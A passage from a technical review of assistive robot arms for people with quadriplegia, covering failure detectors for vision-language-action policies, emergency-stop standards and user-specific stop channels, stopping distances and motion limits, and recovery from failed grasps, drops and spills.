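In the earlier example, the arm receives 20 requests a day and fails at four of them. If its detector catches 85% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes, then on an average day it catches 3.4 failures, misses 0.6 and raises 1.6 false alarms. The misses add up to about four a week.

The probability that an alarm is correct is

P(failure | alarm) = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR),

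where π is the share of attempts that fail, TPR the share of failures the detector catches and FPR the share of successes it flags. Here this is 3.4 out of 5, or 68%.

With the same detector, a smaller share of alarms is correct when the arm is more reliable. If the arm completed 97% of its 140 weekly requests, the detector would catch 3.6 failures a week and raise 13.6 false alarms, so only 21% of alarms would be correct. If the arm completed 99.3%, it would fail about once a week, and only 6% of alarms would be correct. The user would then be interrupted needlessly about 14 times for each real failure, perhaps sometimes while the arm was holding a full cup, and a caregiver who received the alarms by phone would probably stop hurrying to respond.

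The 85% and 10% figures are optimistic for a new home. A detector that good would normally score at least 87% on the ranking measure that Gu and colleagues use. SAFE came close to that on real tasks it had trained on, but scored 64% on unfamiliar ones.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the motion. When the arm carries an empty cup across the tray, a needless stop wastes time and a missed failure does little harm. Near the face, the user could lose a tooth if a failure is missed. A lower detection threshold for the last part of the approach would catch more failures there and add interruptions only during that short stretch.

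### Detectors after SAFE

VLA-FAIL needs no recorded failures. It raises an alarm if the disagreement between chunks is too high or if the policy's last-layer features are too far from those in its training data. It lengthens each computation by 1.3% for π0.5 and 2.2% for X-VLA, a smaller model.

Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector on six real tasks with a measure that reaches 1 if every failure ranks above every success. With π0.5, the scores ranged from 0.63 for a task with cups to 0.96 for stacking a T-shaped block. Combining two signals made the detector more dependable across tasks but did not always raise its score. On a block task with π0.5, disagreement between chunks alone scored 0.95 and the combination 0.81. The policies were trained on data for these tasks, so the results are a poor guide to the detector's performance on new ones.

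SAFE is trained to treat every step of a failed attempt as a failure, including the first few seconds, when the arm may be doing well. Ma and colleagues developed FailureSpot to identify when the failure begins. It first trains a detector on rough labels, which software derives from inconsistent, very small or very large movements. A person then marks the start of the failure in the 15% of available training attempts about which the detector is most uncertain.

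On unseen simulated tasks with π0, FailureSpot scored 90.5% at telling failing steps from healthy ones, compared with 76.6% for SAFE's simpler version. It brought no improvement with OpenVLA, which outputs one movement at a time, so there are no overlapping chunks to compare. The three policies also tended to fail differently: π0 repeated missed grasps, π0-FAST swung about and OpenVLA froze. A detector developed for one policy may therefore need retraining when engineers replace that policy.

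VLA-Scope aims to predict failures while accounting for distribution shift. More than half of the altered OpenVLA runs by Zhu and colleagues succeeded, so such data could help train a detector to recognize harmless changes, though only simulated ones.

Podolinsky and colleagues built VLA-TuG to warn of a failure before it happens. They trained it only on the part of a failed attempt before the obvious mistake, because later steps would teach it to recognize failures that had already happened. Gemini, a vision-language model, marked the time of each mistake from video. For tasks that required an unfamiliar skill, VLA-TuG's early-detection score was 39.0 out of 100, compared with 30.1 for SAFE's LSTM version. On a real Kinova arm attempting unfamiliar tasks, the scores were 25.8 and 25.1, respectively. SAFE scored higher when the researchers also counted alarms up to one second after the marked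 time.

### Limits on misses as well as false alarms

VLA-TuG can also limit missed failures, which SAFE's band cannot. Engineers choose a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures to catch before they happen. Software tests many thresholds on past successes and failures, and accepts only those for which the data support both limits with 90% confidence. If no threshold qualifies, the software reports that the detector cannot meet the requirements.

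According to the abstract, the error limits held in up to 86% of runs on unseen tasks, compared with at most 21% for other methods. Each run repeated the whole experiment with its own training data or set of held-out tasks. There were 14 runs, all in simulation. The 86% refers to the false-alarm limit, which held in six of the seven runs where the software had accepted a threshold. The limit on misses held less often at the same settings. The other methods were judged on all 14 runs, and one met a 15% false-alarm limit in 29% of them, more than the abstract's maximum of 21%.

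| False-alarm limit | Minimum share caught early | False alarms, unseen tasks | Failures caught early, unseen tasks | False-alarm limit held | Minimum catch held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 9.8% | 27.1% | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20% | 35% | 15.5% | 37.0% | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 30% | 45% | 24.5% | 50.6% | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 50% | 65% | 59.2% | 77.6% | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

No threshold passed the software's check for a 10% false-alarm limit, the rate used in the example of 20 daily requests. With the results from the second row, the detector would catch about 1.5 of the four daily failures before they happened and raise 2.5 false alarms. It might catch others after the cup had tipped.

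Podolinsky and colleagues also calculate a minimum probability that an alarm is correct, which is 71% for the second row. This minimum depends on how often the arm fails, and more than half of the attempts in their data failed. For an arm that fails one time in five, the same limits guarantee a probability of only 30%.

Setting both limits in a home would take a long time. Each repetition used 92 to 120 failures for this step, so a user whose arm fails four times a day would have to live with 23 to 30 days of failures before engineers could check whether the detector was good enough. Even with that many failures, the software rejected every threshold in half of the repetitions at most of the stricter settings.

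### Mistakes that look like success

A policy can move the arm smoothly while doing the wrong thing. Seligmann and colleagues warn that their detector can miss failures in which the policy confidently stops or ignores the instruction, because neither its features nor its movements look unusual. Such failures can be common. In the largest simulated dataset that Podolinsky and colleagues collected, the policy acted on the wrong object in 37% of failures. On their real arm, where each task was familiar to the policy, only about 1% of failures were of this kind, and more than half were missed grasps.

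A probe that takes both the instruction and the images as input could learn to detect some of these mismatches. It cannot detect an error made before the policy received the instruction, such as "cap" for "cup", and neither can a vision-language model that measures progress against the same text. Only the user knows what they asked for, so showing the user the instruction or reading it aloud would help more here than a better detector.

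Pain is even harder to detect, because the detectors described above receive images, joint positions and planned movements. They were tested with objects on tables, and nobody was receiving care. A robot arm pulling a sleeve over a sore shoulder may move just as smoothly when it hurts the person as when it doesn't. Labelling can make this worse, because the attempt counts as a success if the sleeve ends up on the person's arm. Training then lowers the failure score for the features recorded while the person was in pain.

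To detect pain, engineers would need signals from the user's body or direct reports from the user, and separate labels for attempts that succeeded but hurt. A camera could watch the user's face, as CRAFTT does, but facial cues are unreliable for some users. A person with no feeling in their legs would show no distress while the arm injured them there, so limiting the measured force would protect them better than reading their expression.

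### The PR2 feeding robot's execution monitor

Henry Evans tested an early assistive feeding robot at home. It was a PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels, with an execution monitor that ran during feeding. The monitor compared signals such as force and sound with those from earlier successful feeding motions, and treated a large difference as a reason to stop. It is one of the methods that detect unfamiliar observations, but it measured contact with the person, which most VLA detectors do not.

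Feeding suits such a monitor because the motion is much the same each time, so a sudden push on the spoon stands out. A general policy that opens drawers and carries cups has no single normal pattern of force. Evans's home trials are also valuable because the newer detectors have been tested only on tabletop tasks and in simulation, but 130 feeding attempts are too few to measure how well a monitor catches rare events. An accident with a 1% chance per attempt has a 27% chance of never occurring in 130 attempts. Engineers could run a contact monitor beside a VLA for the few motions that end at the user's face, and rebuild it with data from that user's meals.

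## Stopping the arm when the user cannot reach a button

Failure detectors miss some failures, and users sometimes want the arm to stop for reasons no detector measures, such as pain or a change of mind. Most robots have a large red stop button, which someone with a high spinal injury cannot press. In the 12-day home study reported in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, the button was on the robot's head.

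### Emergency stops and stop categories

An emergency stop is a function that a person can start with a single action to end or avert a danger. ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), requires the function to work at all times and to override everything else the machine is doing. The machine must then stay still until somebody deliberately resets the stop device, and resetting it must not restart the machine. ISO is reviewing the 2015 edition, which remains current.

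The ISO standard defines an emergency-stop device as "manually actuated", so a speech recogniser or a wince detector may not qualify. Grice and colleagues use the looser term "run-stop" for controls that halt a robot but don't necessarily meet the emergency-stop standards. ISO also forbids using an emergency stop as a substitute for other protection, so an arm that is safe only as long as its user can shout "stop" would break that rule.

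A second standard, IEC 60204-1, divides stops into three categories, which Universal Robots summarises in *Stop Categories*. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. In category 1, the controller brings the robot to an orderly halt and then cuts the power. In category 2, the controller halts the robot and leaves the motors powered. According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, category 2 is not permitted for stopping in a dangerous situation. An arm without brakes sags as soon as it loses power. If it is holding a cup, a category 1 stop leaves time to level the cup before the power is cut, whereas a category 0 stop does not.

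ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, and ISO is revising it to cover service robots in general. The draft revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), lists hazards including collisions, physical contact during interaction, autonomous decisions, and power failure or shutdown. For most hazards, it covers inherently safe design first, then safeguards and complementary measures, which include emergency stops, and then information for the user. ISO does not intend the revision for medical applications, so an arm sold as a medical device may have to meet other standards.

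It is unclear whether the revision has been published. In June 2026, ISO still listed it as an unpublished final draft, registered for approval in July 2025. However, a webinar page from the certification company Intertek, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already refers to a 2026 edition.

### Stop channels that fit the user

A stop channel is any signal the user can give to stop the arm. Grice and colleagues review several early ones used on assistive robots. For the MASTER desktop robot, an occupational therapist placed the stop button wherever the user could still press it, such as under a foot or beside the chin, elbow or shoulder. The DeVAR robot had a "panic switch" near the user's cheek, and it also stopped at a spoken "stop" or any loud noise. A third robot stopped when the user pressed a chin switch once, and this switch was also its main control.

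The table shows what can go wrong with each channel when the arm is working near the face.

| Stop channel | What can block it | What can trigger it by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Cheek or chin switch | A cup or razor in the same space, or a task that needs a still head | Chewing, turning to talk |
| Foot switch | Nothing at the face, but many users cannot move their feet | A leg spasm |
| Spoken "stop" | Food, drink or a toothbrush in the mouth | Conversation, television |
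| Loud noise | Choking, or breathing too weak to shout | A cough, a dropped pan |
| Click on a screen | A gripper in front of the screen or the head tracker | A tremor |
| Gaze | A gripper in front of the target, or eyes shut during a cough | Looking around |
| Muscle signal | Shifted or dried-out electrodes | A spasm, or chewing if the sensors are on the face |
| Wince | A sensor that has slipped or sits too far from the skin | Smiling, a look of disgust |

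The best recent result is for speech. Xiao and Cossovich said "stop" 20 times while VoiceGuard's arm was approaching its target, and the arm halted every time. The median delay from the end of the word to the last joint movement was 210 milliseconds. Twenty successes are still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%, and the speakers were laboratory members who had clear voices and were presumably not eating. A person with dysarthria whose "stop" sounds like "top" needs a detector trained on their own pronunciation. Someone who can speak only during part of each ventilator breath may have to wait to say "stop".

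Forearm muscle signals leave the face free. In the 12-day home study, the software issued a command only when at least 6 of 11 successive classifications agreed, which took 240 to 440 milliseconds. But researchers had to retrain the classifier a median of twice a day, mostly because the sleeve had shifted or the contact with the skin had changed. A user who lives alone could not rely on a stop channel that a researcher has to retrain during the day.

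No single way to stop the arm works for every task, so a user should ideally have two that fail for different reasons. A spoken "stop" and a foot switch complement each other well if the user can move a foot. A chin switch and a head tracker are a poor pair because a badly placed gripper can block both.

### The wouse

Grice and colleagues built a detector for wincing, which they named the wouse, short for "wince mouse". A wince closes the eyes quickly and tightly. Many people with quadriplegia can still wince voluntarily. People also wince naturally at the onset of pain, so the detector might stop the arm before the user has decided to stop it.

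The wouse uses the sensor from an ordinary wireless optical mouse. Mounted on the temple of a pair of safety goggles, it measures the movement of the skin beneath it, just as a mouse measures movement over a desk. When the eye closes tightly, the surrounding muscles pull this skin forward. The researchers chose goggles because muscle and brain sensors usually need prepared electrical contacts on the skin and a lot of wiring.

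The software first discards very small movements, which mostly come from shifting goggles and slight changes of expression. For each remaining movement, it calculates the size and direction, along with the number, combined size and average direction of movements in the past 250 milliseconds. A support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples, then uses these five values to label the movement as wincing or not wincing. If it detects a wince, the software halts the PR2 robot's motors and puts the robot into standby, as the physical button would. A window longer than 250 milliseconds would have improved recognition slightly but slowed the stop.

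In the first study, ten able-bodied people followed instructions on a laptop to wince, nod, shake their head or act out one of six emotions. Each person did each of the nine actions 30 times. The sensor picked up too little movement to analyse for seven people, including two for whom it picked up none. The researchers trained and tested a separate classifier for each of the other three. These classifiers detected 21, 29 and 30 of the 30 winces, and wrongly flagged between 5% and 12% of the other actions as winces. Joy and disgust caused the most false alarms, because both raise the cheeks. When the researchers pooled the three people's data, detection fell from 80 of the 90 winces to 73, which suggests that each user needs their own classifier.

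The second study tested whether contact with the face would trigger false stops. Four able-bodied people each rubbed off nine pieces of masking tape by moving their head against a scraping tool that the PR2 held beside their face. They grimaced strongly and knocked the goggles, but the wouse raised no false alarms. Each person then winced once on purpose, and the wouse detected only two of the four winces. Of the two it missed, the classifier mislabelled one, and the other produced no movement large enough to pass the filter.

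Both results probably have the same cause. Few movements of any kind passed the filter during the scraping task, so little could have set off a false alarm, and the filter also blocked at least one real wince. Four winces are also too few to estimate the detection rate, which could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The researchers later designed adjustable goggles that hold the sensor 0.5 to 1.1 millimetres from the skin. These might fix the missed movements, but the researchers had not yet tested them in a study. Henry Evans contributed to the design, but neither study had a disabled participant.

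A voluntary wince also differs from a startled one. The researchers chose not to provoke real pain or fear, for good ethical reasons, so the studies don't show whether the wouse would respond to the involuntary wince that makes the idea attractive.

### How far the arm moves before it stops

The arm keeps moving while the user notices the problem, gives the signal and waits for the system to respond. At speed v, it travels roughly

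d = v · (t_notice + t_signal + t_halt).

Suppose the arm moves at 0.25 metres per second, and the user takes 0.7 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to say "stop". With VoiceGuard's median delay of 0.21 seconds, the total is 1.31 seconds, and the arm travels about 33 centimetres. That is more than the distance from many wheelchair trays to the user's chin. This calculation slightly overstates the distance because the arm slows down as it halts, but half of VoiceGuard's stops took longer than 0.21 seconds, and a heavier arm might need more time to stop.

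The next table repeats the calculation for other channels with the same reaction time and 0.21 seconds to halt. The three-second gaze is how long users must look at an object to select it in Zhang and colleagues' interface, which has no gaze command for stopping a moving arm.

| Stop signal | Time to give it | Travel at 0.25 m/s | Travel at 0.05 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken "stop" | 0.4 s | 33 cm | 7 cm |
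| Forearm muscle signal | 0.44 s | 34 cm | 7 cm |
| Switch that the user presses slowly | 2 s | 73 cm | 15 cm |
| Three-second gaze | 3 s | 98 cm | 20 cm |

Engineers can set the arm's speed according to how the user signals it to stop. To keep the stopping distance below 5 centimetres, the arm can approach at 3.8 centimetres per second if the user can say "stop", but only at 1.3 if they have to gaze for three seconds. The last 30 centimetres then take about 8 seconds with speech and 23 with gaze. A user might accept the slower approach for a cup of tea but find it unbearable when it is repeated for 30 spoonfuls of soup.

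The 0.7-second figure holds only if the user recognises the danger immediately. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which professional dancers improvised with robot arms while team members sat with a hand over the stop buttons. Once, somebody replayed a recorded movement on the wrong arm while a dancer was leaning back on cushions with her prostheses off. For about ten seconds, people in the room grew uneasy, glancing and making small noises, before the arm came close to the dancer's thigh and the watcher pressed the button. The watcher said afterwards that she had been afraid she hadn't pressed it properly. Her only job was to watch for trouble, so a user who is also eating, talking or looking at the cup may well take longer than 0.7 seconds.

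### Signals that stop and permission that lapses

If a stop channel needs a signal, the arm keeps moving when none arrives, for example because the microphone is unplugged or the user has fainted. A veto window has the same problem. The alternative is for the arm to move only while it keeps receiving permission.

Software can stop the arm when it no longer receives a heartbeat, a message that another program sends at short, regular intervals. The wouse has a heartbeat, and if the robot stops receiving it, the robot beeps and issues warnings. Grice and colleagues note that the robot could stop instead. If the message came every 0.1 seconds and the robot stopped after three missed messages, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second would travel 7.5 centimetres before it began to halt. But the wouse's heartbeat comes from the computer that receives the goggles' data, and it confirms only that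 this computer is connected to the robot. It would apparently continue even if the goggles were lying on the floor.

With a hold-to-run control, the arm moves only while the user holds a switch. Letting go takes very little time, so if the user reacts in 0.7 seconds and the arm takes 0.21 seconds to halt, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 23 centimetres before it stops. That is 10 centimetres less than with a spoken "stop". The arm also stops if the user faints or starts coughing and lets go of the switch.

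The muscle-signal system in the home study worked similarly, moving the robot only while the software recognised a gesture. If the software's confidence was below 75%, it treated the signal as "Rest" and sent no command. The same rule would be dangerous if the arm kept moving until the user made a stop gesture, because a weak or unusual stop signal would be treated as rest and the arm would not stop.

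Holding a switch is tiring. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the arm took 18 seconds on average to bring the mug to the user. If a user with weak muscles had a 2% chance of accidentally releasing the switch in any given second, they would complete only 70% of such deliveries without an interruption, or 89% if they had to hold it only for the last six seconds. Fatigue also tempts people to wedge a switch in place, which removes the protection.

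A spasm can defeat hold-to-run by clamping the user's hand or chin onto the switch, which keeps the arm enabled after the user has lost control. Industrial robots often have a three-position switch for this reason. The robot moves only in the middle position and stops if the operator lets go or squeezes hard. Many users of assistive arms cannot control their force finely enough to use such a switch. They could instead press a switch again every two seconds to keep the arm moving, so that it would stop during a spasm as well as after a faint. However, the arm may continue for two seconds after the last press, travelling 50 centimetres at 0.25 metres per second or 10 centimetres at 0.05 metres per second.

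For most users, a sensible compromise is probably to use a stop signal while the arm is far away and hold-to-run control during its slow approach to the face. People with frequent spasms or very little endurance must depend more on limits that require no action from them.

### Limits that work without the user

Limiting the arm's speed reduces both the distance it travels before stopping and the force of a collision. The arm's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter.

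Force limits are complicated to set because many arms measure motor current and have no force sensor. Current is roughly proportional to torque, the turning force at a joint, but the force on a person also depends on how far from the joint the arm touches them. A joint torque of 10 newton-metres gives 20 newtons at half a metre from the joint and 100 newtons at 10 centimetres. The limit must also leave enough torque to lift the arm and a full cup.

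Contact detection compares the torque at each joint with the torque expected for the planned movement, and treats a large difference as a collision. The threshold is hard to choose for care tasks. DeVAR stopped at obstructions of more than about 2 kilograms (roughly 20 newtons). Judging by the forces in the OpenRoboCare recordings, that threshold would allow at least ten times the usual force during bathing, but could stop the robot while it was rolling someone over.

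Keep-out zones are volumes that the arm may not enter. MASTER and DeVAR separated the arm from the user partly by placing the robot so that its workspace hardly overlapped with the user's. DeVAR could bring a spoon or razor to the user's face only at the very end of its reach. Grice and colleagues object that such separation rules out much of the care people need and is hard to enforce when the robot can drive around.

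A control barrier function makes the boundary gradual. Let h be the distance from the gripper to the edge of a protected zone around the face. The software permits only movements for which

dh/dt ≥ −α · h,

where dh/dt is the rate at which the distance changes and α is a constant. If α is 1 per second, the gripper may approach at up to 25 centimetres per second from 25 centimetres away, at 5 from 5 centimetres away, and not at all at the edge. If the policy proposes a faster approach, the software substitutes the closest movement that satisfies the inequality. Movements away from the face are unaffected. The rule also covers a moving head, provided the cameras track it. If the gripper is 5 centimetres from the zone and the user leans forward at 8 centimetres per second, the gripper has to back away at 3.

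Zhang and colleagues put such a barrier between π0.5 and the arm that brought the mug. π0.5 received new pictures every 0.8 seconds, while the joint controller ran 1,000 times a second, so a limit at the joint controller's level can act long before the policy responds. Their study measured task success and usability but did not test the barrier with people who moved unexpectedly.

Gradual limits are also easier for people to understand. In workshops by Benford and colleagues, the arms locked suddenly when a dancer exceeded a preset limit, and the dancers never learned to sense when this would happen. The researchers suggest robots should resist or give some other warning before they freeze. A user who cannot hold the arm would need to hear or see the warning.

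All of these limits depend on what the system can measure. If the camera loses track of the user's head, the barrier stays around the head's last known position. Xiao and Cossovich point out that limits on speed, force and contact don't capture what the user wants the arm to do. An arm can move slowly and gently, stay out of every forbidden zone, and still deliver the wrong medicine or tea hot enough to scald.

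### When freezing is dangerous

Stopping an arm usually means freezing it in place. This is safe above an empty tray, but not when the arm is tilting a hot drink at somebody's lips, because the drink keeps flowing. An arm frozen across the chest can press on a person who is trying to breathe or cough, and if the brakes have locked, even a caregiver may be unable to push it away. Cutting the power can be just as bad, because a robot holding up the user's arm to put on a sleeve would drop the arm.

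Under ISO 13850, the stop must not create additional hazards, and it may include other actions such as reversing the motion. It must also be designed so that nobody has to think about the consequences before using it. A spoken stop fails this requirement if the user hesitates to say "stop" because the tea might spill.

The safe state, meaning the posture and motor condition the robot enters after a stop, therefore has to depend on the stage of the task. If a cup is at the user's lips, the arm should turn it upright and then withdraw. A fork should come straight out of the mouth without turning, and a razor should move directly away from the skin. If the arm is lying across the body, it should lift clear if it can do so without pushing on anything. Otherwise it should go slack enough for someone to move it while still carrying its own weight, a mode called gravity compensation. Gravity compensation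 helps only if someone is in the room or the user's own breathing and movement can shift the arm.

The best way out is usually the path the arm came in on, because it was clear a few seconds earlier. The user may have moved since, so the retreat should be slow, with a low force limit and contact detection on. Programmers should write these retreats as fixed routines, so that a learned policy that has just failed does not control them. The retreat also needs power, which rules out a category 0 stop at these stages unless a fault cuts the power.

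The robot must also be able to hold its safe state for a long time. ISO 13850 requires a person to reset the stop device by hand, so a user who cannot reach it would have to wait for a caregiver. One smile that the wouse misclassified as a wince could leave the arm unusable for hours. Grice and colleagues propose a "soft-stop" that triggers a safety response without cutting the power completely. They expect people to use it earlier, while a situation is still developing, because a false alarm would be less disruptive. A user who lives alone should also be able to release the soft stop themselves, preferably through a different channel from the one that triggered it, so that a single spasm cannot both stop the arm and restart it.

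## Recovering from failed grasps, drops and spills

A soft stop leaves the arm in a safe state with the request unfinished. For example, a mug may still be on the tray, or it may have fallen and spilled tea under the wheelchair. Recovery means returning to a state from which the task can continue or, if that is impossible, making sure the user is safe and has help on the way.

### The recovery sequence

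*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more complete recovery systems. A tuned π0.5 moves a two-armed robot while a vision-language model receives pictures from four cameras. Before the first attempt, this model writes a success condition based on the instruction, which it then checks periodically. At shorter intervals, it compares recent pictures with the starting scene and outputs whether to intervene, whether the scene is still intact, and a recovery, such as "push the stuck ring down".

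A second policy, trained only on recoveries, has a fixed time to carry out that instruction. If it hasn't learned the instruction or its attempt fails, a human operator steers the robot through the recovery. The operator also takes over when the robot has stalled but the scene is intact. After each recovery by the policy, the model compares the scene with the starting pictures again. Objects don't have to be exactly where they were, as long as the task can restart.

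"Intact" here refers to objects. Before any recovery movement, an assistive arm's software should also check whether the arm or its load is touching the user, and whether anything nearby is hot, wet or sharp. Cameras miss some of this, so the software should also ask the user a yes-or-no question and treat silence as a reason to call someone. If the scene is safe, the arm can retry or approach differently. Otherwise, the software should move the arm away if that won't make things worse, and call for help.

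The final check can miss failures. *Guardian* (2025) tested a vision-language model that judges whether a robot's attempt succeeded. It confirmed about 91% of successes but flagged only 76% of failures. In 61% of the failures it missed, the robot had handled the right object and finished the movement but left the object in the wrong place or state. A mug left half over the edge of the tray would be one such error.

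### Missed grasps

If the gripper misses the mug without moving it, the arm can open its fingers, back off and try again. If each attempt had an independent 80% chance of working, one retry would raise the overall chance of success to 96% and a second to 99%.

But whatever caused the first miss is often still there. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,178 situations in which robot policies had failed at simulated LIBERO tasks, then started six models from them. The table gives average success rates over four sets of tasks for OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.5, a VLA from NVIDIA.

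| What recovery requires | Equivalent with a mug | OpenVLA-OFT | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the action | The gripper missed and the mug hasn't moved | 48% | 30% |
| Adapting the action | The mug has slid a little | 26% | 26% |
| Restoring the object first | The mug is on its side | 14% | 15% |
| Clearing an obstruction | A pill box has fallen in front of the mug | 5% | 1% |

OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of these tasks from their normal starting positions. After a failure, it completed fewer than half, even when a simple retry would have been enough. These figures are rough because OpenVLA-OFT and π0 have identical published scores in seven of the 16 combinations of difficulty and task set, which may be a copying error.

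Recovery improved when the robot carried out shorter action chunks, which gave the policy new pictures sooner. Giving OpenVLA-OFT a picture of the scene from before the attempt also raised its average recovery rate from 23.0% to 26.8%, presumably because the policy could compare it with the current picture to see what had moved.

### Dropped objects

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei et al., 2026) uses the term "intervention-requiring failures" for mistakes that a robot can't easily undo, such as breaking an object or knocking it out of reach. Drops are often failures of this kind, because an arm mounted on a wheelchair may not reach the floor, and the footrest may hide a dropped cup from its cameras. Sometimes the arm can fulfill the request more easily by leaving the cup where it fell and fetching another from the shelf.

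If a glass breaks, the arm should stay away from the pieces. Cameras easily miss clear splinters, and the gripper could carry them to the user's food.

The arm can reach an object on the user's body, but picking it up is risky. The gripper has to close beside the thigh to retrieve a spoon from the user's lap, and a policy trained on tabletops may grip a fold of trousers and the skin underneath. A user with no feeling in their legs wouldn't notice. For now, the arm should probably leave a light, blunt object alone. The software should call somebody if the object is hot, sharp or heavy, or if it has slipped between the thigh and the seat, where it could cause a pressure sore within hours.

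### Spills

Tea can scald within seconds, and soaked clothing holds the heat against the skin. First aid means taking off the wet clothing and cooling the burn under running water for about 20 minutes, which current assistive arms are far from able to do. If a hot drink lands on the user, the software should therefore call for help at once, before asking questions or diagnosing what went wrong. It shouldn't wait for the user to complain, because some users can't feel a burn. The user can cancel the call if it isn't needed.

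If a cold drink spills in the lap of a user who can't dry themselves or shift in their seat, they may sit in wet clothes until a caregiver comes. This is rarely an emergency, but damp skin breaks down more easily under pressure. The arm could hand over a towel if the user can hold one. Wiping the user is much harder, since RoboArena's policies struggled to wipe objects and surfaces.

Liquid may also reach the wheelchair's controls, a ventilator or the tablet through which the user speaks. If the tablet fails, the user can no longer report the spill, so the system needs a way to send an alert without it. The arm should stay out of use until somebody has checked that its joints and cables are dry.

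### RaC: demonstrations that begin in failed states

Policies recover badly partly because their training data contain few recoveries. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID and found a recovery in only 3.68% of the recordings.

With RaC, an operator watches a partly trained policy and takes over with virtual-reality controllers when failure looks imminent. The operator first brings the robot back to a position covered by earlier demonstrations, then completes the current step. After a failed grasp on a mug, this would mean opening the fingers, rising clear and returning to a point above the tray before grasping again. A heat map on the operator's screen shows where the grippers were most often in the original demonstrations. The recording ends after the current step because later steps would start from situations that the operator and policy had produced together,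 which the policy might never reach alone.

Backing off is easier to learn than grasping because the arm can start a good approach from many positions above the tray, but only a few finger positions will hold the mug. Once the policy can back off reliably, it can try the grasp several times.

A RaC policy trained on 5 hours of data succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials of putting a shirt on a hanger and hanging it up with two arms. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75.0% on a similar task with about 89 hours of data. The comparison is loose because the robots differed, but RaC also outperformed HG-DAgger in Hu and colleagues' own laboratory. Operators using conventional interventions mostly pushed the task forward, recording three to ten times as much correction as recovery.

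Policies from later rounds of RaC training made more recoveries and succeeded more often. Retries may have helped, but the later policies had also learned from more data.

Training on recoveries doesn't necessarily improve ordinary runs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues added recovery demonstrations to the training data of GR00T N1.5. Its success rate from failed states rose from 17.8% to 21.2%, but its rate from normal starting positions rose only from 86.5% to 87.2%. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from normal positions fell slightly. The added demonstrations started from collected failures, whereas RaC's operators responded to a running policy, which may partly explain the difference in results.

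RaC also needs someone who can anticipate a failure and steer two arms out of it. A user who cannot intervene can't record these recoveries, so a caregiver, an installer or a remote operator would have to.

### Reinforcement learning on the robot's own failures

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy according to how well its own attempts turn out. *π*0.6* (2025) combines such attempts with corrections from people. This roughly halved failures in making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, and more than doubled the pace of work on some of the harder tasks.

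The learning itself causes failures, because the robot has to try movements whose results are uncertain. Li, Lei and colleagues designed FARL to prevent the ones that would need a person. A network predicts the consequences of the policy's next few movements, and the software calculates

risk = P₀ + γP₁ + γ²P₂ + …,

where Pₖ is the predicted probability of a serious failure k steps ahead and γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. If the risk exceeds a limit, a recovery policy takes over. With γ at 0.9 and probabilities of 1%, 5% and 20% over three steps, the risk is about 0.22. With a limit of 0.1, the recovery policy would act before anything had broken.

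On a real arm, FARL reduced such failures by 73.1% during training. The tasks were pushing an object around a wall, pushing one past a moving obstacle, and kicking a ball. Preparing each task took 30 to 60 minutes of steering by hand, including deliberate failures. In simulation, FARL still had about 880 to 3,400 failed episodes per task over a million training steps. That many failures is tolerable with a simulated puck, but it seems wise to rule out this kind of learning beside a person's face even if it caused only ten.

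### Diagnosis and re-planning

A vision-language model can suggest a correction that fits the mistake. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) trains one to identify the type of failure from video, such as a gripper closing too weakly or too late, and to output a correction in a fixed format that a robot controller can use. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, built a dataset from 5,202 real robot recordings for a similar purpose. Their model gives corrections as text and visual guidance, and it helped a vision-language-action (VLA) model recover from failures in real-robot tests.

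The VLA-TuG detector also predicts the type of failure, but on unfamiliar real tasks its top prediction was only 8% more accurate than always choosing the most common type. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore suggest taking the three most likely types and responding to the riskiest, which is sensible near a person. If the three are a missed grasp, a stalled arm and a slipping cup of tea, the arm should respond as if the cup were slipping.

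Recova provides the clearest before-and-after figures. An AI coding agent built a simulated copy of each workstation, caused failures in it and developed 25 recovery skills. The researchers then ran four tasks on real robots, with 20 trials for each figure.

| Task | First policy | After further training | With recovery as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a pencil box | 20% | 70% | 85% |
| Stacking rings | 35% | 75% | 90% |
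| Drawing a mahjong tile | 25% | 85% | 90% |
| Discarding a mahjong tile | 15% | 80% | 85% |
| Average | 23.8% | 77.5% | 87.5% |

Most of the improvement came from further training, which included human demonstrations. Adding recovery raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 80 trials, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference is real, recovery resolved about 44% of the remaining failures.

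Liu, Cheng and colleagues also report that human takeovers on the tile-drawing task fell from seven of eight episodes in the first round of data collection to none of seven in the fourth. With only seven episodes in that last figure, the true takeover rate could still be about one in three.

### When persistence is dangerous

A policy that hasn't learned to recover tends to repeat the action that just failed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues observed that repeated attempts often made the consequences worse. On one set of tasks, the six models succeeded an average of 38.3% of the time at the stage before the failure and 5.0% after its effects had settled.

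The force can also grow. In one simulated assembly run, a policy that Hu and colleagues had trained only on full demonstrations kept pressing with excessive force until the part went in, and the run counted as a success. The same behaviour against a clenched jaw or a stiff elbow would injure the user. The force limit should therefore be set outside the policy and stay the same for every attempt, and the arm should move away from the user before trying again.

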